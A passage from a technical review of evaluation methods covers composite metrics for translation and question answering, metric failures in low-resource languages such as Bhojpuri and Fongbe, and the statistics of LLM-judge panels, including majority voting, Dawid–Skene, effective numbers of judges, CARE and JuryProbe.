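| TriviaQA | 2,906 | The same four, plus ROUGE, coherence, complexity and two scores for following instructions |
| NarrativeQA | 150 | METEOR, ROUGE, BLEU, three versions of BERTScore, overall reward, following instructions, truthfulness, safety, code readability, code style |
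| SemEval | 90 | METEOR, ROUGE-L, BERTScore, coherence, helpfulness, two overall scores, five scores for code |

The searches on Natural Questions and TriviaQA largely agree. Both datasets ask factual questions without supplying a passage, and both have thousands of ratings. METEOR is the only metric in all four rows, but every row has some form of ROUGE, so word overlap with a reference answer seems useful throughout. The safety and code scores in NarrativeQA's row and the code scores in SemEval's look like noise from a small sample. But sample size can't fully explain them, because a search on all four datasets together, with about 7,700 ratings, also kept the code style score. Scores from one reward model are likely to overlap, so a search may keep one in place of another whose name would fit better.

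Pooling datasets doesn't give them equal influence on the weights. When the team combined its two sets of summaries, BenchmarkLLM and SummEval, to fit weights for coherence, the search selected BARTScore, BERTScore and BLEURT. The search on BenchmarkLLM alone had included all three among its five metrics, while the search on SummEval alone had included only BLEURT of the three. BenchmarkLLM supplied 1,035 of the 1,545 ratings. A pooled composite can therefore suit the largest dataset and still fit the others poorly.

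None of the question-answering composites was tested on another dataset, so these lists are only indirect evidence about transfer. The comparison by Ryan and colleagues comes closest to a test on entirely new tasks. In it, MetaMetrics' original metrics did worse than a well-chosen single metric, even after refitting.

### Languages in which metrics stop working

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) describe how they ranked WMT translation systems for 32 language pairs before any human had rated them. They normally combined five scores: two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A), MetricX-24, xCOMET, and CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference. For each metric, they subtracted the median system's score and divided by the distance between the best system and the 25th percentile, so that a few very bad systems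 could not stretch the scale. They then averaged the results with equal weights.

The organisers correlated the metrics' scores with one another on about 14,000 paragraphs per language pair. CometKiwi and xCOMET scores correlated well for Czech to Ukrainian but hardly at all for English to Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal.

| Language pair | CometKiwi and xCOMET | CometKiwi and MetricX | The two LLM judges | GPT-4.1 judge and xCOMET |
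|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–Ukrainian | 0.794 | 0.696 | 0.708 | 0.573 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 0.494 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.268 |
| English–Marathi | 0.179 | 0.785 | 0.610 | 0.034 |
| English–Maasai | 0.124 | 0.403 | 0.460 | −0.085 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 0.030 | 0.517 | 0.503 | −0.008 |

These are Pearson correlations between metrics, with no human ratings involved. A low value still suggests that at least one of the two metrics tracks quality poorly. If two metrics make unrelated errors, their correlation with each other is the product of their correlations with true quality, so two metrics that each correlate with quality at 0.7 would correlate with each other at 0.49. On the same assumption, if CometKiwi had a correlation of 0.7 with quality in Bhojpuri, its correlation of 0.030 with xCOMET would mean that xCOMET's correlation with quality was about 0.04. A high value is weaker evidence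 that both metrics track quality well, because metrics trained on the same ratings can agree by making the same mistakes.

The low correlations in Bhojpuri are more likely due to xCOMET than to a narrow range of quality, which can also lower correlations. The systems' Bhojpuri scores ranged from 2.3 to 40.6 on chrF++, a metric that counts the character sequences and words a translation shares with a reference. In Marathi, for example, CometKiwi, MetricX and the judges agree reasonably well with one another, and only the correlations involving xCOMET drop sharply.

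Kocmi and colleagues dropped all five metrics for Bhojpuri and Maasai and ranked systems by chrF++ alone. They acknowledge that chrF++ often correlates poorly with human judgements, but it has no component whose training might not have covered these languages, and they had good human references. They could not use chrF++ for Marathi because they had no references. They also left out CometKiwi wherever references were missing, because MetricX and xCOMET then run without references and work much as CometKiwi does. The Marathi ranking therefore gives a quarter of the weight to xCOMET, whose correlations with the other three metrics lie between 0.03 and 0.32.

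Errors in these rankings matter because the organisers used the rankings to choose which systems human raters would assess, typically 18 per language pair, and the automatic rank is the official result for every system left out.

Metrics can also fail on particular kinds of output. In the English-to-Vietnamese results, GPT-4.1 gave EuroLLM-9B an average of 9.4 out of 100, and MetricX also ranked it near the bottom. But xCOMET scored it above NLLB, a dedicated translation model that averaged 53.9 from GPT-4.1. EuroLLM does not officially support Vietnamese, so it may have answered in another language. Kocmi and colleagues warn that metrics without references can score fluent text in the wrong language highly, so their prompt to the LLM judges names the target language.

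A small study of two West African languages shows how such a component can affect a composite score. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, had native or fluent speakers rate 50 translations from each of three language models. They also ran automatic metrics on 2,500 sentences from these models and a fourth. The Fongbe results were as follows.

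| Model | Human rating (1–5) | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.20 | 7.18 | 0.356 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.05 | 1.87 | 0.375 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.03 | 4.97 | 0.365 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | not rated | 0.53 | 0.432 |

COMET ranks the four models in the opposite order to BLEU. Nobody rated Qwen's translations, so its last place is based on the other metrics, but human raters scored Gemini clearly above two models that COMET ranks ahead of it. If a developer converts both metrics to z-scores and averages them, Gemini gets 0.24 and Qwen 0.25, so the composite ranks Qwen slightly higher, even though the team considered it too poor to send to human raters. Adding COMET with a positive weight, as one would in German, cancels most of BLEU's contribution.

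Adjovi and colleagues blame the language model inside COMET, which had no Fongbe in its training data. They found that a related model represents almost all Fongbe sentences alike, with an average similarity of 0.996. The average was nearly the same (0.995) for Hausa, which was in the related model's training data. They give no figure for English or German, so it is unclear how unusual these values are.

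The study's other main finding, that the metrics work better for Fongbe than for Hausa, is much less secure. As evidence, the study reports a perfect rank correlation (ρ = 1.0) between BLEU and the human ratings for Fongbe, against 0.5 for Hausa. But in the Fongbe rankings it lists, BLEU and the human ratings disagree on which model is second and which is third, so ρ is 0.5 there too. Those two models have human ratings of 1.05 and 1.03, near the bottom of the scale, so their order means little. For chrF++ on Hausa, the listed rankings give ρ = −0.5, but the study reports 0.5.

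Even a true ρ of 1.0 would be weak evidence, because three systems can be ranked in only six ways. A metric that ranked them at random would match the human ranking one time in six and reach a ρ of at least 0.5 half the time, so no rank correlation across three systems can be significant at the usual 5% level. The clear findings here come from the large gap between Gemini and the others, and from COMET's failure to detect it.

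Word-overlap metrics, which WMT fell back on for Bhojpuri, work only if the references are sound. Adjovi and colleagues gave 50 Fongbe references collected from the web an average quality rating of 2.94 out of 5. One was in Chinese, an encoding error had garbled another, and about a third were religious text.

A learned metric can still work in a language that lacks human ratings. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) compared four metrics with human rankings of three systems on 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto. The table shows how often each metric scored the better translation of a pair higher.

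| Metric | Spanish to Esperanto | Esperanto to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| chrF++ | 55.8% | 67.2% |
| COMET | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| MetricX | 66.3% | 70.8% |

COMET and MetricX did best, although their developers had not fitted them to any Esperanto ratings. De Gibert and de Gibert had told readers to treat these learned metrics with caution and had chosen chrF++ as their main metric, partly because of findings from the WMT25 evaluation task, but the learned metrics did better in their own test. Both metrics are built on language models whose training data included Esperanto, and much of Esperanto's vocabulary resembles that of Spanish and other Romance languages, so Esperanto is an easy case for transfer.

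Each direction has only 294 comparisons after excluding two tied sentences, so COMET's lead over chrF++ in Esperanto amounts to about 11 comparisons. One person ranked the translations in each direction, and both rankers co-wrote the paper. MetricX's lead over BLEU in Esperanto is large enough to take more seriously.

How well a component works in a language can also change between versions. For MetricX-25, the developers replaced the underlying model, mT5, with Gemma 3, which covers more languages. On the 2024 data, segment-level accuracy rose from 53.9% to 57.7% for Japanese to Chinese, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for English to Spanish. They think this suggests that Gemma understands Japanese or Chinese better, though they also changed the architecture and training and ran each experiment only once. Weights fitted with the older version would probably give the new one too little influence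 for Japanese to Chinese.

### When equal scores mean different quality

A metric can rank systems well within each of two languages and still be useless for comparing scores between them. Subtracting 0.3 from every score in one language leaves all the correlations within that language unchanged, so the usual tests cannot detect the shift.

In an extreme case, Adjovi and colleagues found that BERTScore, which compares a translation's word vectors with those of the reference, gave Claude Sonnet 4 nearly the same score in Fongbe (0.884) and Hausa (0.878). Human raters gave the Fongbe translations 1.03 out of 5 and the Hausa ones 4.19. Different people rated the two languages, and the Fongbe raters reported weaker reading skills, but these differences can hardly explain a three-point gap.

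In the preliminary WMT25 rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average xCOMET score was 0.574 for Czech and 0.267 for Egyptian Arabic, while the GPT-4.1 judge gave it 91.5 and 84.5. The xCOMET score is more than 50% lower for Arabic, and the GPT-4.1 score is 8% lower. The rankings include no human ratings, so it's unclear how much worse the Arabic translations really are. But a developer who accepted only systems with an average xCOMET score above 0.5 would accept at least 22 for Czech and reject every system for Egyptian Arabic, including some that GPT-4.1 scored above 80.

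WMT avoids the problem in its final ranks by not comparing results across language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues rescale the results within each pair so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets the number of systems. Shy-hunyuan-MT has a 1 in both Czech and Egyptian Arabic, which means only that it came first in each.

The human ratings used to train metrics also differ, since WMT now uses MQM for some language pairs and Error Span Annotation for others. MetricX-25 handles this with a label in the input that specifies which kind of score to predict. Its developers had few Error Span Annotation scores, so they trained that setting on older direct assessment scores, which use the same range. One model can then predict both kinds of score, but this doesn't establish that an 80 from Czech raters and an 80 from Japanese raters reflect equal quality. To set a common threshold, a developer needs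 rated outputs in each language, preferably from raters with the same training, to find out which human rating a given metric score usually corresponds to.

### LLM judges on parallel texts

Researchers can test whether LLM judges are consistent between languages, without human labels, by showing them the same content in each language. Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models this way in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using five tasks, including question answering, mathematics and summarisation, and 25 languages in total. The judges received instructions in English that named the language of the text. They either called each answer correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5.

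Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater. They report an average of about 0.3, but the values in their main table average 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Agreement with the English verdicts was generally higher for European languages such as Spanish and German than for Arabic or Telugu. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, was not clearly more consistent than the other models.

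These figures make the judges look worse than they were. Every answer tested was the dataset's own reference answer, so the expected verdict was always "correct", and kappa is low when one label dominates. Rearranging its formula gives the raw agreement. If a judge calls a share p of answers correct, chance agreement is p_e = p² + (1 − p)², and the verdicts in two languages match on a share p_e + κ(1 − p_e) of the items.

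| Judge and task | Called correct | Fleiss' κ | Matching verdicts in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3, question answering | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5's kappa is a quarter of GPT-4o's, even though its verdicts matched across languages far more often. Llama's low kappa reflects real inconsistency, since the model changed its verdict between two languages almost a third of the time.

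A more serious limit is that the test contains no wrong answers, so it can show only whether a judge rejects good answers more often in some languages. A judge that approved everything would have perfect accuracy and no inconsistency but would be useless. The test can't show whether judges miss more errors in Telugu than in German, which matters more for most uses. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe those judges better than current ones.

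LLM judges can rank systems the same way in two languages even when their verdicts on single answers often differ. Suppose system A answers 80% of questions correctly and system B 60%, and the judge in each language reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. In both languages, the judge passes 68% of A's answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 56% of B's. The two languages' verdicts on the same answer match only 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.32. But with 1,000 answers per system, the 12-point gap is more than five times its standard error, so A comes first in both languages almost every time.

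High agreement can also hide a reversed leaderboard. Suppose the judge makes no errors in the first language, and its only error in the second is to reject 30% of A's correct answers, perhaps because of how A phrases them. In the second language, the verdicts still match 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74, but A passes on only 56% of its answers and B on 60%, so B comes first. A developer who needs only a ranking should therefore check whether the judge's error rates differ between systems within each language, because a single agreement figure doesn't show this.

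## How panels of LLM judges combine votes, and what shared errors cost

Developers who distrust a single LLM judge often ask several to assess the same output, hoping the majority will outvote any judge that is wrong. How well this works depends partly on the rule for combining verdicts, but much more on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

### Majority, mean and median

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed replacing GPT-4 as a judge with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model judged the output without seeing the others' verdicts. They combined "correct" or "incorrect" verdicts by majority vote, but averaged the scores when the judges compared two chatbot answers on a five-point scale, because three judges often produced no clear majority on that scale.

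A majority vote ignores how strongly each judge prefers an answer. Suppose two judges slightly prefer answer A (+1 each) and a third strongly prefers B (−3). A wins the vote, but the average score is −0.33, which favours B. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining verdicts from 11 to 20 small models. On pairs of summaries, the average rating agreed with human preferences 68.3% of the time, against 60.0% for majority vote. On five other datasets, the results ranged from the vote leading by 0.1 points to the average leading by 3.4.

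The mean is also sensitive to a single faulty judge. If five judges score an answer 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3.4 and the median is 4. *RoPoLL* (2026) proves that when some judges fail in arbitrary ways, the error of an averaged panel has no upper limit, and it proposes a robust rule instead. The paper tests the rule by injecting artificial faults into the scores of 13 open models. The rule's largest advantages over averaging, up to a thousandfold, came when the faults produced extreme outliers. Scores on a five-point scale can't be that extreme, and one faulty judge in a panel of three can shift the mean by at most 4/3 of a point. A median protects only against failures in a minority of the judges, since an error shared by most of them shifts the median too.

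### Weights based on accuracy

If the judges' errors are independent and their accuracies are known, the best rule for a yes/no question is to weight each judge's vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. Three judges with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first judge's vote always decides the result. The weighted vote is therefore right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a simple majority.

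A developer who has the human labels needed to measure accuracy can also use them to fit the weights directly. AutoMetrics, described earlier, generates LLM judges and weights them by regression on human ratings, but a single model runs all the judges. The study by Kohli, discussed below, uses a panel of different models with weights fitted to human labels.

### Dawid–Skene estimation

A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates each judge's error rates without any human labels. It usually starts by treating the majority verdicts as provisional true labels, then alternates between two steps:

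1. *Estimate the error rates.* Taking the current labels as correct, compute the share of responses that are harmful, π, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
2. *Estimate the labels.* Using those rates, compute the probability that each response is harmful.

For the second step, let H be the probability of the observed votes if the response is harmful, and S their probability if it is harmless. Each is a product with one factor per judge, which assumes that the judges err independently once the true label is fixed. By Bayes' rule,

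P(harmful | votes) = πH / (πH + (1 − π)S).

Suppose the first step estimates π as 0.3 and the accuracies of judges A, B and C as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, on harmful and harmless responses alike. A flags a response, while B and C pass it. Then H = 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072, S = 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048, and the probability of harm is 0.0216 / (0.0216 + 0.0336) = 0.39. A majority vote would have labeled the response safe without showing how uncertain that label was. When the first step runs again, this response counts as 0.39 of a harmful one and 0.61 of a harmless one. The program repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

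The method estimates the truth only from the pattern of agreement, so shared errors can badly distort its results. If A and B always give the same verdict, the starting majority always equals that verdict, and the first step estimates an error rate of zero for both. The second step then reproduces their verdicts with certainty, and the program stops, even if C was the most accurate judge.

Results on real panels are mixed. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, Dawid–Skene beat majority vote on three of six datasets, by up to 10.5 percentage points. But on two sets of paired chatbot responses, where people had chosen the better or the safer one, it scored 55.1% and 54.8%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, while majority vote scored 70.1% and 69.8%. The judges may have agreed most strongly about something other than quality, such as length, and Dawid–Skene may have fitted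 its labels to that instead.

### The Condorcet theorem and the effective number of judges

The argument for adding judges goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, an odd number k of voters each choose the right one with the same probability p above one half, and their votes are independent. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over every j above k/2,

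where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j voters are right. This rises with k and approaches 1. For p = 0.7, three voters reach 78.4% and nine reach 90.1%. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority worse.

Judges are independent here if, given the right answer, one judge's error doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Nine copies of one judge, by contrast, all make the same errors, so if that judge is 70% accurate, so is their majority vote.

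Real panels lie between these extremes, and the effective number of judges is a way to express where. Let eᵢ be 1 if judge i errs on an item and 0 otherwise. Suppose each eᵢ has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of k such errors consists of k variances σ² and k(k − 1) covariances ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the share of judges that err:

Var = (σ² / k)(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

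For m independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number,

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a mean error correlation of 0.391 give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. A tenth would raise this to 2.21. As k grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so no number of judges with this correlation is worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. (The ceiling on composites of similar metrics comes from the same arithmetic.)

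The effective number describes how much averaging reduces the variance of the panel's errors. Two panels with the same effective number can differ in accuracy, with one right 70% of the time and the other 95%.

### Nine models on inference tasks

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which studied nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three natural language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from their most common label. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, where the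 better answer is fixed in advance.

| Dataset | Panel majority | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The prediction comes from a simulation. For the inference datasets, Kohli sorted the items into three difficulty levels by how much people disagreed about them, and measured how often each judge gave each label at each level. The simulation then drew the nine judges' votes independently at those rates and took the majority. On MNLI, the real panel scored 22 points lower than the simulated one and only 0.2 points higher than the best judge.

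When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong far more often than independent judges would be. They were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. That is an error rate of 9.1%, compared with the roughly 0.02% that Kohli estimates for unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges. Unanimity was still informative, since accuracy was only 63.1% on the 681 items on which they were not unanimous.

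Choosing models from different companies did little to make the errors independent. Error correlations were about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly lowered the effective number on MNLI, to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%. According to Kohli, a 2025 study of more than 350 language models by Kim, Garg and colleagues also found heavily shared errors, with models agreeing on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

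Better ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Two of the methods in the table fit their weights to the human labels on four fifths of the items and were tested on the rest.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
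| Weighted by error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Weighting votes by accuracy barely changes the results here because the judges are similarly accurate, ranging from 0.644 to 0.718 on MNLI. The five least accurate judges have a total weight of 3.30 and the four most accurate 2.78, so the weights can never overturn a five-to-four vote. In practice they only break ties, which occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items. Log-odds weights would do little more. On a yes/no question, they would reverse one of the 126 possible five-to-four splits, by a very small margin.

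Weights based on the correlations between judges' errors can shift votes more. On RewardBench, they closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes, but on AlphaNLI they lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Apart from this unstable method, the best result came from Dawid–Skene, which closed about a tenth of the gap on AlphaNLI.

### How far the result can be trusted

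In the inference datasets, an answer counts as an error if it differs from the most common human label, even on items where people disagree. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items. On 22 of these, no label had a majority among the annotators, and across all 51, an average of 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Some of these answers are defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

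Ambiguity also creates correlated errors, even when judges share no flaw. If an item splits people 51 to 49, about half of any group of judges will "err" on it, while an obvious item will produce almost no errors. Kohli estimated this effect by drawing ten human labels per item independently. The ten simulated people had an effective number of only 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. With the same error correlations, nine people would have effective numbers of about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9, which are fairer baselines for the models than nine. The models' effective number is still far lower on MNLI (2.18 against 5.5), but the gap is smaller on AlphaNLI (2.5 against 3.9). Kohli recommends caution when the effective number is below half the actual number, but the ten simulated people would also fall below half on SNLI and AlphaNLI.

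Other evidence suggests that ambiguity is only part of the explanation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67. On RewardBench, where the answers don't depend on a human majority, it was 1.99. However, Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagree, and some items may be hard for language models for other reasons. The simulation counts that kind of difficulty as a failure of independence. This makes little practical difference to a developer, because the panel gets those items wrong either way.

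All four tasks ask for one label from a short list, and the result may not carry over to open-ended scoring. The comparison with the best judge also depends on knowing which judge is best, which a developer may not. Kohli picked the best judge using the same labels that measured its accuracy, which tends to overstate that accuracy. This is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points on SNLI, but it could account for part of the 2.5-point lead on AlphaNLI. The best judge also changed with the dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI but scored 68.3% on MNLI, 3.7 points below the panel. A developer who chose it for its SNLI results would have done better on MNLI with a majority vote.

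### Beating the average judge and losing to the best

Verga and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about panels. They had people check whether answers to factual questions contained the reference answer, then measured agreement between those labels and the judges' verdicts with Cohen's kappa. The column of averages is calculated from their figures. HotpotQA appears twice because they tested it with one search and with several.

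| Questions | Command R | Haiku | GPT-3.5 | Average of the three | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.736 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.902 | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.885 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, one search | 0.815 | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.840 | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, several searches | 0.886 | 0.849 | 0.827 | 0.854 | 0.871 |
| Bamboogle | 0.885 | 0.898 | 0.846 | 0.876 | 0.896 |

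The panel beats the average of its members in every row, but it beats its best member in only two, by 0.014 and 0.004. Kohli says this study compares the panel with the average judge, but the study's tables list each judge separately, and those results agree fairly well with his own finding.

A majority vote can beat the average judge and still lose to the best one, because it corrects a weak judge when the others are right but overrules a strong one when the others are wrong. In the earlier example of independent judges with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, compared with 70% for the average judge and 90% for the best. The example shows that a panel of independent judges can fail to beat its best judge, which Kohli calls impossible. His claim does hold for judges of similar accuracy, such as his nine on MNLI. Shared errors shrink the panel's gain over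 the average judge, so a smaller difference in accuracy is enough to put the best judge ahead.

A panel is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best. Haiku had the highest kappa on three of the five sets and Command R on the other two. Averaged over all five, the panel's kappa was 0.861, slightly higher than the 0.853 from always using Haiku, the best fixed choice, and well above GPT-3.5's 0.818.

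The panel's advantage over GPT-4 depended partly on the prompt. On Natural Questions, GPT-4's kappa was 0.627 with the standard prompt and 0.725 when it was told not to overthink the task. The same change cut GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.509 and the panel's to 0.699, well below Haiku's 0.757. One failing member was enough to lower the panel's score, because its vote decided the result whenever the other two disagreed.

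Verga and colleagues also compared judges' rankings of nine chatbots with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers. The panel's Kendall's τ was 0.778 and Haiku's was 0.722. Nine chatbots form 36 pairs, so the panel agreed with Chatbot Arena on the order of one more pair than Haiku did.

Panels have a clearer advantage against biases that are specific to one model. On Bamboogle, panel members overrated their own answers more than other judges did. Across the chatbots in the study, the differences between the panel's accuracy scores and the human ones had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. A vote can cancel the bias when one judge favours its own answers and two others don't, but it can't remove a preference that all three share. This panel was also seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo at the prices of the time.

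### Modelling the causes of shared error

*CARE* (confounder-aware aggregation) tries to separate quality from other features that influence several judges at once, such as length or formatting. Suppose judge A's score is quality plus twice the effect of length, and judge B's is quality plus the effect of length. Then 2B − A removes the effect of length completely. When judges respond to length to different degrees, as here, unequal or negative weights can recover information that a simple average loses. Kohli argues that with about 2.2 effective votes, no weighting can extract a third vote, but this doesn't follow from the formula for effective votes, which describes a simple average of judges with similar correlations.

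Zhao and colleagues have to estimate these influences from the scores alone. For numerical scores, the program starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of judges is related after accounting for the other judges' scores. It splits this matrix into two parts. One has few non-zero entries and represents direct links between particular judges. The other has a simple structure that can arise when a few hidden factors each influence many judges. The program treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights each judge by its relation to that factor.

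A second version handles yes/no labels and preferences. It sorts the judges into three groups whose verdicts should be independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It estimates the judges' typical verdicts for each combination of true label and confounder from how the three groups' verdicts vary together, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each label.

The method's weakest assumption is that quality is the strongest factor the judges share. If all the judges respond more to length than to quality, the method will label length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when such an error seems possible. In a set of conference peer reviews, one factor that the method treated as a confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, which is at least a plausible source of bias.

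On six datasets with numerical scores, the first version had the smallest average error of all the methods tested. The paper's headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to majority vote on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers. The reduction is 9% relative to a plain average, which does better than majority vote there. UltraFeedback's scores come partly from GPT-4, so agreement with them isn't purely agreement with people. On all six datasets with labels or preferences, the second version beat a plain average, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The first version was less reliable on those datasets and scored 54.3% on one set of preferences, where majority vote scored 62.6%.

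These gains are larger than Kohli's, but the two studies differ in several ways. The judges here were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and some were probably poor enough to leave more room for improvement. Zhao and colleagues also used labels for 15% of each dataset to choose the method's settings. A developer with that many labels could use them to pick the best single judge or to fit weights. The paper's main comparisons include neither approach, so they don't show whether modelling shared causes works better than picking a good judge.

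In a separate test, the judges received answers that contained only a stock phrase. A majority vote marked "Thought process:" correct 67.4% of the time, while CARE never did. CARE helped less with "Solution", lowering the rate from 55.8% to 37.1%.

### Juries on rubric scoring

Newer models still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of outputs with human judgements, including chemistry answers, essays by learners of English and chatbot replies to health questions. The judges scored each output on rubric criteria. The study also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for the permitted answers instead of writing text.

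A jury that took the median verdict of the three language models was never significantly more accurate than the best of the four judges, and on three of the nine sets it was significantly worse. The comparison favored the best judge because the team picked it with the same labels that measured its accuracy. But Gemini was the best judge on seven of the nine sets, so a developer who used Gemini throughout would have matched or beaten the jury on those seven.

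The largest loss, 12.8 points, was on the essays. Gemini agreed with the human rating on 29.8% of criteria, DeepSeek on 15.0% and Luna on 14.1%. The jury reached about 17%, below the average of its members. All the judges tended to rate the essays lower than people did, and the two less accurate ones could outvote Gemini. On 64% of the essay ratings, all four judges were wrong, so no rule that picks one of their verdicts could have been right. On the other sets scored in levels, this share was 17% to 32%.

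Rao and Callison-Burch then took the errors Jev was most confident about and checked whether the language models repeated them. On the sets scored in levels, 96.0% of the models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have, given how often each model gave that answer to comparable items. The human raters had disagreed on most of these items, so some of the errors may again be reasonable judgements. That explanation doesn't work for the health replies, where physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 sampled errors. The language models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts on these replies, whereas independent errors would have produced 10.

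### When every judge accepts a false claim

Some evaluations use a panel to decide which outputs need closer checking. They accept an output if the judges agree and send it to a person or a slower system if they don't. This procedure can't catch a mistake that every judge makes.

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often that happens with factual claims. They took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and made false versions by changing a number or replacing a name. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) then judged each claim without reference material. The "false-consensus lift" is the share of false claims that all three judges accept, divided by the share expected if they erred independently. For example, if each judge accepts 20% of the false claims and their errors are independent, all three should accept the same false claim 0.2³ = 0.8% of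 the time. If all three actually accept the same 8% of false claims, the lift is 10.

| Change to the claim | Correlation between judges' misses | False-consensus lift |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.402 | 3.13 |
| Name | 0.368 | 18.13 |

The lift is almost six times as high for names, even though the misses are slightly less correlated. Lift depends strongly on how often each judge errs. If each of the three judges misses a share p of the false claims, they can't jointly miss more than p, so the lift can't exceed p / p³ = 1/p². The maximum is 4 for judges that each miss half of the false claims, and a lift of 18 is possible only if each judge misses less than about 24%. A high lift means that all three judges miss the same claim much more often than independent judges with the same miss rates would. A panel with a higher lift doesn't necessarily accept more false claims, so a developer also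 needs the rate of unanimous misses.

When Zhou and Lin gave the same judges a trusted reference text with each claim, the judges never unanimously accepted a false claim. Without the text, they had lacked evidence, and additional judges working from memory would probably have lacked it too.

JuryProbe estimates the correlation and the lift on a set of claims known to be false. It labels the panel high-risk if the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5 and the excess is significant in a permutation test. If the panel is high-risk, every claim the majority accepts is checked again against a reference. Checking all accepted claims without a diagnosis would mean the same second checks, so the diagnosis saves effort only when the panel is not labelled high-risk. That was the result in all ten trials on a control set designed to be low-risk. Skipping the second check there avoided looking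 up references for about 28% of the claims and raised the rate of wrongly accepted claims by 0.4 percentage points.

Zhou and Lin don't claim that their rule can reliably clear panels in ordinary use, and the rule doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. When a simple search program found the references, the second check still reduced false acceptances but also rejected more true claims. The low-risk label also went out of date when the mix of claims changed, so a developer would need to keep collecting new labelled claims to check that it still applied.

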